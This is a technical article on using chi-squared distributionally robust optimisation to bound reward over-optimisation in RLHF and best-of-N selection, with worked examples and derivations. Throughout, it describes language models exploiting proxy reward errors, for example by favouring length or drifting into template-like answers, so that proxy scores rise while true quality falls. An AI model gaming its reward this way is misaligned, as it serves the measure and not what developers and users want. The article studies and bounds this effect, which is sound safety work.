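# Chi-squared distributionally robust optimisation as a bound on reward over-optimisation

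## Proxy rewards, selection and the chi-squared divergence

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for optimisation problems in which the probabilities are uncertain. It picks the option with the best worst-case expectation over a set of probability distributions. A common choice is the set of all distributions within a given chi-squared divergence of a reference distribution, for which a short inequality bounds the worst case. AI developers often optimise a system on an imperfect measure of what they want, which favours behaviour that scores better than it should. The same inequality bounds this effect using the chi-squared divergence between the system's original and optimised behaviour.

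### Why designers optimise a proxy

The true reward is the quantity designers want a system to achieve, but they can seldom observe it. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a self-driving car, whose reward function would have to weigh arrival time against passenger comfort, compliance with traffic laws and other factors, many of which are hard to measure. Designers therefore write down or learn a proxy reward and optimise that instead. Laidlaw and colleagues also study a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars regulate the flow of a larger number of human drivers. The true reward there is the negative of total commute time. Average vehicle speed is a sensible proxy because, under ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes.

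With language models, the obstacle is mostly cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model against the reward model's scores. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says a reward model is used because training generates too many responses to pay people to rate them as they are produced.

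The reward error of a response is its proxy reward minus its true reward. A positive error means that the proxy overrates the response.

### Over-optimisation

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) illustrate it with exam scores, which track knowledge fairly well until students have strong incentives to raise them and some students cheat. In machine learning, optimising a proxy reward typically raises the true reward at first. Past some point, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls, which is called over-optimisation.

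Measuring over-optimisation takes many judgements of true quality. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human judges. They treated the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" reward and used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score throughout.

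They did the optimising in two ways. Best-of-N draws N responses from the starting policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, step by step. Under both methods the gold score rose and then declined. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy (a measure of how far the policy has moved, defined below), Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

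best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and on its training data. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), at a height of α²/(4β), so halving β doubles both the distance the policy can usefully travel and the gain available there. Larger proxies had smaller β. The best-of-N formula also passed a fair test: Gao and colleagues chose it from data up to N = 1,000, and it then held in an experiment that went up to N = 60,000.

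Two of their findings matter for the choice of divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for a comparable amount of optimisation, so they concluded that KL should not be used to compare different methods. Adding a KL penalty to the training objective did not raise the gold score attainable at a given KL. The penalty acted like early stopping, although they warn that this result could be sensitive to hyperparameters. They also acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want.

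*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same curve in a newer method, rubric-based training, which developers use for tasks without checkable answers, such as medical advice. A language model, the judge, scores each response against a list of written criteria, and the weighted share of criteria met is the proxy reward. Yang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B on medical prompts with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they graded its answers on a separate benchmark with both that judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about twenty times as much. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science prompts, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

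The stronger judge is also a model and may be wrong. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in the judge would shift its curve up or down without changing its shape. A bias that changes with the policy could change the shape, and they concede that the curves alone cannot rule this out. They also report that the policy drifted into template-like answers late in training, which fits over-optimisation better than it fits a failing judge.

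Training the proxy on more data raises the peak gold reward, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number M of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold reward grew roughly as √(log M). For their smallest proxies, log M fits about equally well, but on either curve each equal increase in reward requires multiplying the data. This slow growth is a reason to ask how far one can safely optimise a proxy despite its existing errors.

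Only some imperfect proxies make the true reward rise and then fall. Karwowski and colleagues ran simulations in small artificial environments (grids, trees, random decision processes) and saw the true reward drop in 19.3% of their experiments. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that exceeds the true reward by the same constant everywhere does no harm, because it ranks every response correctly. Gao and colleagues calculate that if true reward and reward error are independent and normally distributed, the expected true reward still rises with the proxy, but more slowly. With equal variances, it rises half as much. They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. The damage therefore comes from errors concentrated on the behaviour that optimisation favours, for instance when a reward model has learned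 that longer answers are better and keeps rewarding length after it has stopped improving quality.

### Optimisation as reweighting

A policy gives every possible behaviour a probability. For a language model the behaviours are the possible responses to a prompt. The reference policy is the one from which optimisation starts, and the optimised policy differs from it only in how likely each response is. Dividing the new probability of a response y by the old one gives the density ratio,

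w(y) = π(y) / π_ref(y),

where π is the optimised policy and π_ref the reference policy. A response with w = 3 has become three times likelier. The ratio makes sense only if the reference policy gives positive probability to everything the optimised policy does. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, the mean of w under the reference policy is always 1, and some responses can gain only if others lose. The mean of any quantity under the optimised policy equals the mean of w times that quantity under the reference policy. This holds for the reward error too, so whatever optimisation does to the average error, it does through w.

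Best-of-N and RLHF produce different w. Under best-of-N, ties aside, a response whose proxy reward beats a fraction u of the reference policy's responses has w = N·u^(N−1). With N = 4, the median response becomes half as likely and the one with the highest proxy reward becomes four times as likely. RLHF usually maximises the mean proxy reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, and the exact solution has w proportional to exp(proxy reward / λ). When λ is small, the penalty is weak and w rises steeply with proxy reward.

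*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of over-optimisation under the exponential rule. A model has three possible outputs, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true acceptabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy combines acceptability with a spurious score and ranks the third output highest. Before optimisation the proxy still looks informative, because it ranks the two common outputs correctly and the third rarely appears. With a small enough λ, the optimised model puts much of its probability on the third output.

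A two-outcome example shows how to measure such a shift. Suppose the reference policy produces an overrated response 2% of the time and an ordinary one otherwise, and optimisation raises that rate to 20%.

| Response | Reference probability | Optimised probability | w | (w − 1)² | log w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10 | 81 | 2.303 |
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.816 | 0.034 | −0.203 |

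The chi-squared divergence is the variance of w under the reference policy:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_ref[(w − 1)²] = 0.02 × 81 + 0.98 × 0.034 ≈ 1.65

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the mean of log w under the optimised policy, with natural logarithms:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log w] = 0.20 × 2.303 + 0.80 × (−0.203) ≈ 0.30

The chi-squared and KL divergences are both zero when the two policies are the same and positive otherwise, and both depend on the order of their arguments. A large w increases the chi-squared divergence much more, because it squares w while the KL divergence takes its logarithm. In the example, the rare response contributes 1.62 of the total chi-squared divergence of 1.65.

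*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses the coverage coefficient C, which is the mean of w under the optimised policy and always equals 1 + χ². Here, C is 0.20 × 10 + 0.80 × 0.816 ≈ 2.65. The name comes from the theory of learning from fixed datasets, where C indicates how well data from the reference policy cover the behaviour of another policy.

Conventions for χ² differ by a factor of two. The definition above, used throughout, has no ½ in front. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, and Huang and colleagues define the divergence as the mean of ½(w − 1)², which would give 0.83 in the example. Converting from their convention to the one used here doubles every value of the divergence and every limit on it, and halves the coefficient of any penalty that multiplies it, so Duchi and Namkoong's limit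 of ρ/n becomes 2ρ/n.

### Occupancy measures and ambiguity sets

A car or a game-playing program takes many actions in a row, and each action affects which situations come next. The occupancy measure extends the idea of a response distribution to this case. It is the distribution of states s and actions a that a policy visits, with later steps discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ]

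The indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, the first step has weight 0.1, the second 0.09 and the third 0.081. The factor 1 − γ makes the occupancy measure sum to 1. Karwowski and colleagues leave it out, so their version sums to 1/(1 − γ). A policy's return, meaning its discounted total reward multiplied by 1 − γ, is then the mean reward under its occupancy measure. Density ratios and χ² are defined as before, with μ_π in place of π. Laidlaw and colleagues stress that μ_π includes information about where a policy's actions lead as well as about the actions themselves.

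DRO starts from a different practical problem. A planner wants the decision x with the smallest expected loss ℓ(x, Z), where Z stands for the uncertain facts, but has only an estimate of Z's distribution. A decision that looks best under the estimate may owe part of its appeal to errors in the estimate. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, list several names for this effect in different fields, among them the optimizer's curse and error maximisation. DRO guards against it by assuming the worst within reason:

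min over x of max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ℓ(x, Z)]

For rewards in place of losses, the minimum and the maximum change places. The set 𝒫 is the ambiguity set, the collection of distributions that the planner is not prepared to rule out. Kuhn and colleagues trace the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Later work surrounds a reference distribution P_ref, typically the observed data, with a neighbourhood of adjustable size. With the chi-squared divergence the ambiguity set is

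𝒫 = { P : χ²(P‖P_ref) ≤ δ }

and δ sets how much misestimation the planner wants protection against. At δ = 0 only P_ref is left and the problem becomes ordinary optimisation. An ambiguity set can also consist of reward functions, when the uncertainty concerns what the designers want.

A chi-squared ambiguity set and a chi-squared limit on an optimised policy allow the same reweightings w. In DRO, the planner looks for the w that makes the average loss largest, whereas training on a proxy arrives at a w that makes the proxy reward large and picks up some reward error in the process. A selection bound limits how far such reweighting can raise the average reward error above its level under the reference policy. If the overrated response in the example has an error of 1 and the ordinary one an error of 0, the average error rises by 0.18, from 0.02 to 0.20. The selection bound on this rise depends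 only on χ² and the spread of the errors under the reference policy.

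## How much selection can raise an error

### The bound in four lines

Write e(y) for the reward error of a response y, ē for the mean error under the reference policy and σ for the standard deviation of the error there. Since E_π[e] = E_ref[w·e] and w has mean 1 under the reference policy,

E_π[e] − E_ref[e] = E_ref[w·e] − E_ref[e]

= E_ref[w·e] − E_ref[w]·E_ref[e]

= Cov_ref(w, e)

The rise in the mean error is exactly the covariance, under the reference policy, between the factor by which optimisation multiplies a response's probability and the amount by which the proxy overrates it. In the earlier two-outcome example, optimisation raised the probability of an overrated response from 2% to 20%, so the covariance is 0.02 × 10 × 1 − 0.02 = 0.18.

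The fourth line is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a covariance by the two standard deviations. Its proof is short. For any number t, the mean of a square cannot be negative, so

0 ≤ E_ref[((w − 1) − t(e − ē))²] = χ² − 2t·Cov_ref(w, e) + t²σ²

Setting t = Cov_ref(w, e)/σ² and rearranging gives Cov_ref(w, e)² ≤ χ²·σ², and hence

E_π[e] − E_ref[e] ≤ √χ² · σ

If σ is 0, the error is the same for every response and both sides of the inequality are 0. Selection also cannot lower the mean error by more than √χ²·σ. The same bounds hold for tasks with many steps, with occupancy measures in place of response distributions.

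The bound still holds when the error is rarer. Suppose the overrated response had a reference probability of 0.2% instead of 2%, and optimisation still raised it to 20%. The errors would look smaller under the reference policy, with σ falling from 0.14 to 0.045, but w would be 100 and χ² would rise from 1.65 to 19.6. The product √χ²·σ would be 0.198, which again equals the rise in the mean error.

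Since true reward is proxy reward minus error, the bound also gives a guarantee about what designers care about:

change in true reward ≥ gain in proxy reward − √χ² · σ

The same inequality caps the gain in proxy reward at √χ² times the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. The right-hand side of the guarantee can therefore be positive only if the errors vary less than the proxy reward under that policy. Optimising a noisier proxy may still improve the true reward, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it will.

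With many prompts, the inequality holds for each prompt separately. Averaging over prompts and applying Cauchy–Schwarz again shows that the average error rises by at most √(average χ²) × √(average within-prompt variance of the error). Overrating every answer to a prompt by the same amount does not increase this bound, because selection only chooses among answers to the same prompt.

### The uncentred version

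Theoretical work on bandits (decision problems in which each choice earns a single reward and has no later consequences) often uses a variant that does not subtract the means:

E_π[|e|] = E_ref[w·|e|] ≤ √(E_ref[w²]) · √(E_ref[e²]) = √(C · E_ref[e²])

The last step uses E_ref[w²] = E_π[w] = C, the coverage coefficient. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use this inequality in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* to analyse methods that pick among a language model's responses. They state it up to an unspecified constant and with ½ in front of the divergence. This makes the first factor 1 + χ²/2, which is at least half of C, so a constant of √2 is enough.

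The uncentred version suits learned reward models because it needs only the mean squared error on responses from the reference policy. Developers can reduce this error by fitting the model to data on those responses. Huang and colleagues concede that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's quality, so their results may be conservative.

In the two-outcome example, the uncentred version limits the mean error to √(2.65 × 0.02) ≈ 0.23. The centred version gives 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20, the true value. The centred limit is never looser, because ē + √χ²·σ is at most √(1 + χ²)·√(ē² + σ²). The gap is widest for a proxy that overrates everything equally. If every response has an error of 5, σ is 0 and the centred limit is 5, which is correct, while the uncentred limit at C = 2.65 is 8.1. But the uncentred version also limits the average size of the errors, whatever their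 sign. That matters when the aim is to match some better policy, since the proxy may underrate that policy's responses as well as overrate others.

### The worst case over a chi-squared ball

Nothing in the derivation depends on how the optimised policy came about. The bound therefore holds at once for every distribution in a chi-squared ambiguity set of radius δ:

max over P with χ²(P‖P_ref) ≤ δ of E_P[e] ≤ ē + √δ · σ

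The left-hand side is the inner maximisation of a DRO problem, which Kuhn and colleagues call nature's subproblem. An imagined adversary knows every error and shifts probability to make the mean error as large as the ambiguity set allows.

Duchi and Namkoong solve this problem for n data points that start with equal weight. Let uᵢ be the adversary's change to the weight of point i. The changes must sum to zero, their squares must sum to at most a limit set by δ, and no change can be below −1/n, because a weight cannot be negative. Without the last condition, the largest mean is exactly the right-hand side above, by Cauchy–Schwarz. The bound therefore equals the worst case over the chi-squared ball when the weights that attain the bound are all non-negative, and otherwise overestimates the worst case.

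An optimiser that maximises the proxy reward usually does less damage than this adversary, because its w correlates with the error only to the extent that the proxy reward does. The actual rise in the mean error is √χ²·σ times the correlation between w and e under the reference policy. The bound sets that correlation to 1, as it must when nothing is known about it.

### When the bound is exact

Cauchy–Schwarz holds with equality only when w − 1 is a non-negative multiple of e − ē. For a given χ² this leaves one candidate:

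w = 1 + √χ² · (e − ē)/σ

Each response gains or loses probability in proportion to how far its error lies from the mean. The response with the lowest error loses the most, and its weight reaches zero when √χ² equals σ/(ē − e_min), where e_min is the lowest error. So a policy that attains the bound exists if and only if

χ² ≤ σ² / (ē − e_min)²

The condition matches the one Duchi and Namkoong give for data points.

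The shape of the errors strongly affects how far the bound stays exact, as two cases with four equally likely responses show. In the first, the errors are 0, 0, 0 and 4, so one response is badly overrated. The mean is 1, the variance is 3, and the lowest error is 1 below the mean, so the bound is exact up to χ² = 3/1² = 3. In the second, the errors are 4, 4, 4 and 0. The variance is still 3, but the mean is 3 and the lowest error is 3 below it, so the bound is exact only up to χ² = 3/3² = 1/3.

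| Limit on χ² | Bound on the rise (both cases) | Largest possible rise, errors 0, 0, 0, 4 | Largest possible rise, errors 4, 4, 4, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

In the first case, χ² = 3 gives w = (0, 0, 0, 4), which puts all the probability on the overrated response. No policy on four equally likely responses can have a larger χ², so the bound is exact over the whole range. In the second case, the adversary has dropped the only accurately rated response when χ² reaches 1/3, with w = (4/3, 4/3, 4/3, 0). The mean error is then 4, the highest possible, but the bound keeps growing and reaches 6 at χ² = 3.

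The bound is the same for two error patterns that have the same standard deviation. In the first, which designers fear most, most responses have small errors and a few are badly overrated, and the bound is accurate. In the second, the proxy overrates all but a few responses, and the bound is too pessimistic.

### The policy that a chi-squared penalty produces

The bound suggests maximising the proxy reward minus √χ²·σ, which is a lower limit on the true reward up to a constant. In practice it is easier to subtract a multiple of χ² itself, and this is still a lower limit, because for any λ > 0

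√χ² · σ ≤ λχ² + σ²/(4λ)

and the last term does not depend on the policy. With R̃(y) for the proxy reward, the problem is to choose w so as to

maximise E_ref[w·R̃ − λ(w − 1)²] subject to E_ref[w] = 1 and w ≥ 0

A Lagrange multiplier ν for the first constraint lets one solve for each response separately. The expression w·R̃ − λ(w − 1)² − νw is a downward parabola in w, and its derivative is zero at w = 1 + (R̃ − ν)/(2λ). If that value is negative, the best permitted choice is w = 0. Writing τ for ν − 2λ gives

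w(y) = max(0, (R̃(y) − τ)/(2λ))

where τ is the threshold at which the weights have mean 1. Responses whose proxy reward is below τ disappear, and above it the weight rises in a straight line. Huang and colleagues give the same solution, with a coefficient β that equals 2λ here. For proxy rewards between 0 and R_max, no response becomes more than 1 + R_max/(2λ) times likelier, whereas under a KL penalty w grows exponentially with the proxy reward.

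While λ is large enough that no response drops out, τ is the mean proxy reward minus 2λ. The covariance identity, applied to the true reward instead of the error, then has a simple consequence:

change in true reward = Cov_ref(R̃, true reward)/(2λ)

If the proxy is positively correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, every such λ improves the true reward. Harm can begin only after some responses have dropped out.

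For example, suppose four equally likely responses have proxy rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards 0, 1, 2 and 0. The proxy is correct except on the response it scores highest, so the errors are 0, 0, 0 and 3. The covariance between the proxy and true rewards is 0.125.

| λ | w | χ² | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Rise in mean error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
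| 0.75 | 0, 0.67, 1.33, 2 | 0.56 | 2.33 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0, 0, 1, 3 | 1.50 | 2.75 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| 0.125 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The true reward peaks at λ = 0.75, exactly where the first weight reaches zero, and then falls to zero while the proxy reward keeps rising. This is a small example of over-optimisation. In the last row, the optimiser acts as the adversary in nature's subproblem would, putting all the probability on the single overrated response. There, w is linear in the error and the bound is exact. A chi-squared penalty thus keeps the error within known limits at each λ, but a designer who sets λ too low can still lose all the true reward.

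### Best-of-N

Best-of-N has no penalty coefficient, only N, and its chi-squared divergence follows from N alone. Suppose that the proxy is continuous, so that ties never occur. The density ratio is then w = N·u^(N−1), as before, with u the fraction of the reference policy's responses that a response beats. Under the reference policy, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so

C = E_ref[w²] = ∫₀¹ N²·u^(2N−2) du = N²/(2N − 1)

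χ² = C − 1 = (N − 1)²/(2N − 1)

For large N this is close to N/2. The selection bound becomes

rise in mean error ≤ σ · (N − 1)/√(2N − 1)

Ties can only reduce χ². If the system breaks them at random, each tied response gets the average of their weights, which lowers the variance of w.

The right-hand side is the largest possible expected maximum, measured from the mean, of N independent draws from a distribution with standard deviation σ. The same limit applies to the expected error of the returned response, because that error cannot exceed the largest error among the N candidates, and equals it when the proxy ranks responses by their errors. Sigeiti Moriguti first treated symmetric distributions. Gumbel (1954), in *The Maxima of the Mean Largest Value and of the Range*, extended the result to any continuous distribution with a finite variance. Hartley and David (1954), in *Universal Bounds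 for Mean Range and Extreme Observation*, derived it using the calculus of variations.

Anyone who knows the distribution of the errors can therefore also replace the bound with that distribution's expected maximum. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates the values for the normal distribution. The figures below for the exponential and uniform distributions follow from means that Balakrishnan, Buono and Longobardi (2020) list in *On cumulative entropies in terms of moments of order statistics*. The column for symmetric distributions follows from a bound they credit to Arnold and Balakrishnan. All figures except those in the χ² column are in standard deviations above the mean.

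| N | χ² | Bound, any distribution | Bound, symmetric distributions | Exponential | Normal | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.29 | 1.13 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| 16 | 7.26 | 2.69 | 2.03 | 2.38 | 1.77 | 1.53 |
| 100 | 49.25 | 7.02 | 5.01 | 4.19 | 2.51 | 1.70 |

At N = 4 the choice of distribution hardly matters. At N = 16 the bound is about one and a half times the normal figure, and at N = 100 it is almost three times. The gap keeps widening because the bound grows like √(N/2), while the normal maximum stays below √(2 log N). If the proxy reward and the error are jointly normal, the rise is only the normal figure times their correlation.

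For each N, however, some distribution attains the bound. Equality requires w to be linear in the error, so the error must be a constant plus a positive multiple of u^(N−1). For N = 2, this makes the error uniformly distributed. *Equivalence of Hartley—David—Gumbel and Papathanasiou bounds and some further remarks* (Balakrishnan and Balasubramanian) links the 1954 bound for two draws to a known characterisation of the uniform distribution. For N = 16, the distribution is very lopsided. Half of the responses have practically the lowest error, and even a response with more error than 95% of the others is less than halfway up the range.

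Errors can come close to the bound without following this exact curve. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain kind of response 1% of the time, the proxy ranks it above everything else with an error of 1, and all other responses have no error. With N = 16, the mean error rises by 1.39 standard deviations, which is less than it would for normal errors. With N = 100, there is a 63% chance that the candidates include at least one such response, and the mean error rises by 6.27 standard deviations, against a bound of 7.02. A designer who tested only at N = 16 and extrapolated with the normal distribution would expect a rise of 2.51 standard deviations at N = 100.

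The formula for χ² also assumes that the N candidates are independent. If the system instead steers later candidates away from earlier ones, but each candidate taken alone still follows the reference policy, no selection rule can make a response more than N times as likely as it was under that policy. A density ratio between 0 and N with mean 1 has a variance of at most N − 1, so the bound becomes √(N − 1) standard deviations, or 3.87 for N = 16 and 9.95 for N = 100. This bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. *Maximizing the expected range from dependent observations under mean-variance information* (Papadatos, 2014) reports the best possible bound on the expected maximum of dependent draws, due to Bertsimas, Natarajan and Teo. For draws with equal means and variances, it reduces to the same √(N − 1).

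## Variance-based regularisation

Statisticians arrived at the chi-squared bound while studying how to choose between options using limited data. The option with the best sample average has usually been partly lucky, and a chi-squared ambiguity set around the sample corrects for this. When results vary enough, the correction is exactly a penalty on the standard deviation of each option's results.

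### Penalising the standard deviation

Let θ stand for an option, such as the settings of a model, and ℓ(θ, X) for its loss on a data point X. The risk of θ is its mean loss over the whole population, which nobody observes. The standard approach, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the θ with the lowest mean loss on a sample of n points. Duchi and Namkoong start from known results of the following form, which hold with high probability for every θ at once:

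risk ≤ sample mean loss + C₁ · √(variance of the loss / n) + C₂/n

An option with a low sample mean may therefore still have a high risk if its losses vary a lot, and ERM ignores this.

In 2009, Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil proposed minimising the sample mean plus a multiple of the sample standard deviation divided by √n. Kuhn and colleagues credit them with showing that this can approach the best achievable risk faster than ERM does as data accumulate. The objective is hard to minimise because the standard deviation of the loss usually isn't convex in θ, even when the loss itself is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima). Duchi and Namkoong illustrate this with the loss |θ − X|, where X is equally likely to be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. The standard deviation is 0.75 at θ = 0, falls to 0.71 at θ = ±0.25, then rises to 1.41 at θ = ±2 and is constant beyond that. The sum of the mean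 and standard deviation has two minima, near θ = ±0.1. In a model with thousands of parameters, an algorithm can get stuck in a much worse false minimum. Kuhn and colleagues cite a proof that some simple problems with a mean-variance objective are NP-hard even when the loss is convex, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist.

The penalty also rises when some losses are unusually low. Suppose one option has losses of 4, 4, 4 and 0 on four data points, and another has a loss of 4 on all of them. The first is never worse and is much better on one point. But its mean plus one standard deviation is 3 + 1.73 = 4.73, against 4 for the second, so the penalised rule picks the second.

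### A ball around the sample

Duchi and Namkoong replace the penalty with DRO. Their ambiguity set contains every reweighting of the n observed points with χ² ≤ 2ρ/n, where ρ sets the degree of caution, and they choose the θ with the lowest worst-case mean loss. If the loss is convex, the worst-case mean is a maximum of convex functions and so is also convex, which means every local minimum is global. Because weights cannot be negative, lowering the loss on one point never raises the worst-case mean. With χ² ≤ 1, both options in the four-point example have a worst-case mean of 4.

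Their first theorem shows how closely this worst case matches the penalty. If all losses lie in an interval of length M and s² is their sample variance, then

max(0, √(2ρs²/n) − 2Mρ/n) ≤ worst-case mean − sample mean ≤ √(2ρs²/n)

The right-hand inequality is the selection bound with χ² = 2ρ/n. The left-hand inequality shows that this bound overestimates the worst case by at most 2Mρ/n, which shrinks faster than the penalty as n grows. With M = 1, s = 0.5 and ρ = 3, the difference between the worst-case mean and the sample mean is between 0.046 and 0.061 at n = 400, and between 0.0060 and 0.0061 at n = 40,000.

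The penalty is exact if the sample variance is at least 2ρM²/n, because the adversary's weights then stay non-negative. Duchi and Namkoong prove that once n exceeds about 44ρM²/σ², where σ² is the population variance, the probability that the penalty is not exact is at most exp(−nσ²/(11M²)). For the numbers above, this threshold is about 530 data points, where the failure probability is less than one in 100,000. A second theorem extends the result to hold simultaneously for all options whose variance exceeds a threshold. An optimiser needs this stronger form because it compares every option on the same sample.

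*Distributionally Robust Submodular Maximization* (Staib, Wilder and Jegelka, 2018) considers rewards instead of losses. It studies how to choose a set of items with diminishing returns, such as sites for facilities or the first people to inform in a social network, using a limited number of samples. The worst-case mean reward is the sample mean minus, rather than plus, √(2ρs²/n), provided that no sampled reward lies too far above the mean. Staib and colleagues also show that when the variance is too small for this formula, the worst-case distribution gives the highest rewards no weight, and the mean falls by at least the smaller of √(2ρs²/n) and s² divided by the distance from the mean to the highest reward.

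### The general bound and other divergences

The upper half of Duchi and Namkoong's theorem holds for any reference distribution, as the Cauchy–Schwarz argument already showed. Kuhn and colleagues prove it by another route, the dual problem, in which a price λ per unit of divergence replaces the limit r on χ². For a given price and any constant λ₀, the worst case is at most

E_ref[ℓ] + λr + E_ref[(ℓ − λ₀)²]/(4λ)

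The best λ₀ is the mean loss, which turns the last term into the variance divided by 4λ. The best λ is then the standard deviation divided by 2√r, and substituting it gives the mean plus √r standard deviations.

Other divergences behave like chi-squared when the ball is small. Kuhn and colleagues consider divergences of the form E_ref[φ(w)], where φ is smooth near w = 1 and scaled to have the same curvature there as (w − 1)². If the loss is bounded, the worst case is again the mean plus √r standard deviations, with an error that becomes negligible relative to √r as r shrinks. The KL divergence has half that curvature, so a KL ball of radius r gives √(2r) standard deviations.

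The small-ball formula can be badly wrong for larger shifts. In the earlier example, where optimisation raised the rate of an overrated response from 2% to 20%, the KL divergence was 0.30 and the standard deviation of the error was 0.14. The formula gives a rise in mean error of √0.60 × 0.14 ≈ 0.11, but the actual rise was 0.18. The chi-squared version is an upper bound at every radius.

### Choosing between two policies

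Suppose a developer evaluates each of two policies 400 times, with graded rewards, and sets ρ = 3. Each policy's robust score, the worst-case mean, is its sample mean minus √6 standard errors, as long as no reward is more than about 8 standard deviations above the sample mean.

| | Sample mean | Standard deviation | Standard error | Penalty | Robust score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.62 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.608 |
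| Policy B | 0.64 | 1.0 | 0.050 | 0.122 | 0.518 |

Policy B has the higher mean, but policy A has the higher robust score. B's lead of 0.02 in the mean is 0.4 times the standard error of the difference. If the two true means were equal, B would lead by at least this much about a third of the time.

With no other information, B is still somewhat more likely to be the better policy, so the robust rule gives up a small expected gain to avoid a possible large loss. If the means and deviations stayed the same, B would overtake A only after about 12,000 evaluations of each.

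The right value of ρ depends on how many options the developer compares. For a single policy with roughly normal averages, the sample mean exceeds the true mean by √(2ρ) standard errors with probability at most exp(−ρ), or 5% for ρ = 3 (the exact normal figure is 0.7%). Suppose there are 100 policies as noisy as B, all with a true mean of 0.62. The highest of their sample means will on average be 2.51 standard errors too high, at about 0.745. At ρ = 3, that policy's robust score is 0.623, which beats A, although its true mean is no better. Adding log 100 ≈ 4.6 to ρ keeps the combined chance of such an error below 5%. With ρ = 7.6, this policy scores 0.55 and A scores 0.60.

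### Guarantees and their cost

Duchi and Namkoong prove a guarantee of this kind for the option that minimises the worst-case mean. With probability at least 1 − C₁exp(−ρ), its true risk is at most its worst-case mean plus C₂ρ/n. They call this bound a certificate because the worst-case mean can be computed from the sample. The constants depend on the loss and on the range of options. For linear models with d parameters, the probability that the bound fails is at most 2exp(c₁·d·log n − c₂ρ), so ρ must grow at least in proportion to d log n. This version of the theorem also requires ρ to be at least 22, so the two-policy example must use the normal approximation.

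A second result compares the chosen option with the alternatives. With high probability, its risk is at most

the minimum over θ of { risk of θ + 2√(2ρ · variance of the loss of θ / n) } + Cρ/n

If some option has low risk and a nearly constant loss, the middle term is close to zero and the shortfall shrinks roughly like 1/n. Otherwise it shrinks like 1/√n, the usual rate for ERM.

Duchi and Namkoong illustrate this difference by estimating the median of a variable X that is 0 with probability 1/√n and otherwise equally likely to be −1 or 1. The loss is |θ − X| − |X|, so the best choice, θ = 0, has a loss of 0 on every point. Since nearly half the sample lies at each end, a slight imbalance pushes ERM to −1 or 1. For n ≥ 20, ERM's risk exceeds the lowest possible risk by at least 1/√n with probability at least 8.8%. With ρ = 3 log n, the robust rule's risk is within (45 log n)/n of the lowest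 with probability at least 1 − 4/n.

The constants matter because 45 log n/n is smaller than 1/√n only when n exceeds about 330,000. Duchi and Namkoong also admit that the example is contrived. Subtracting |X|, the loss of the best option, removes the variance, but in practice this requires knowing the best option. They find a more modest benefit in a similar problem without the subtraction, where X is either −B or B, with B slightly more likely, and ERM often picks −B. The robust rule stays at 0 or above, which halves the excess risk but doesn't change how fast it shrinks as n grows.

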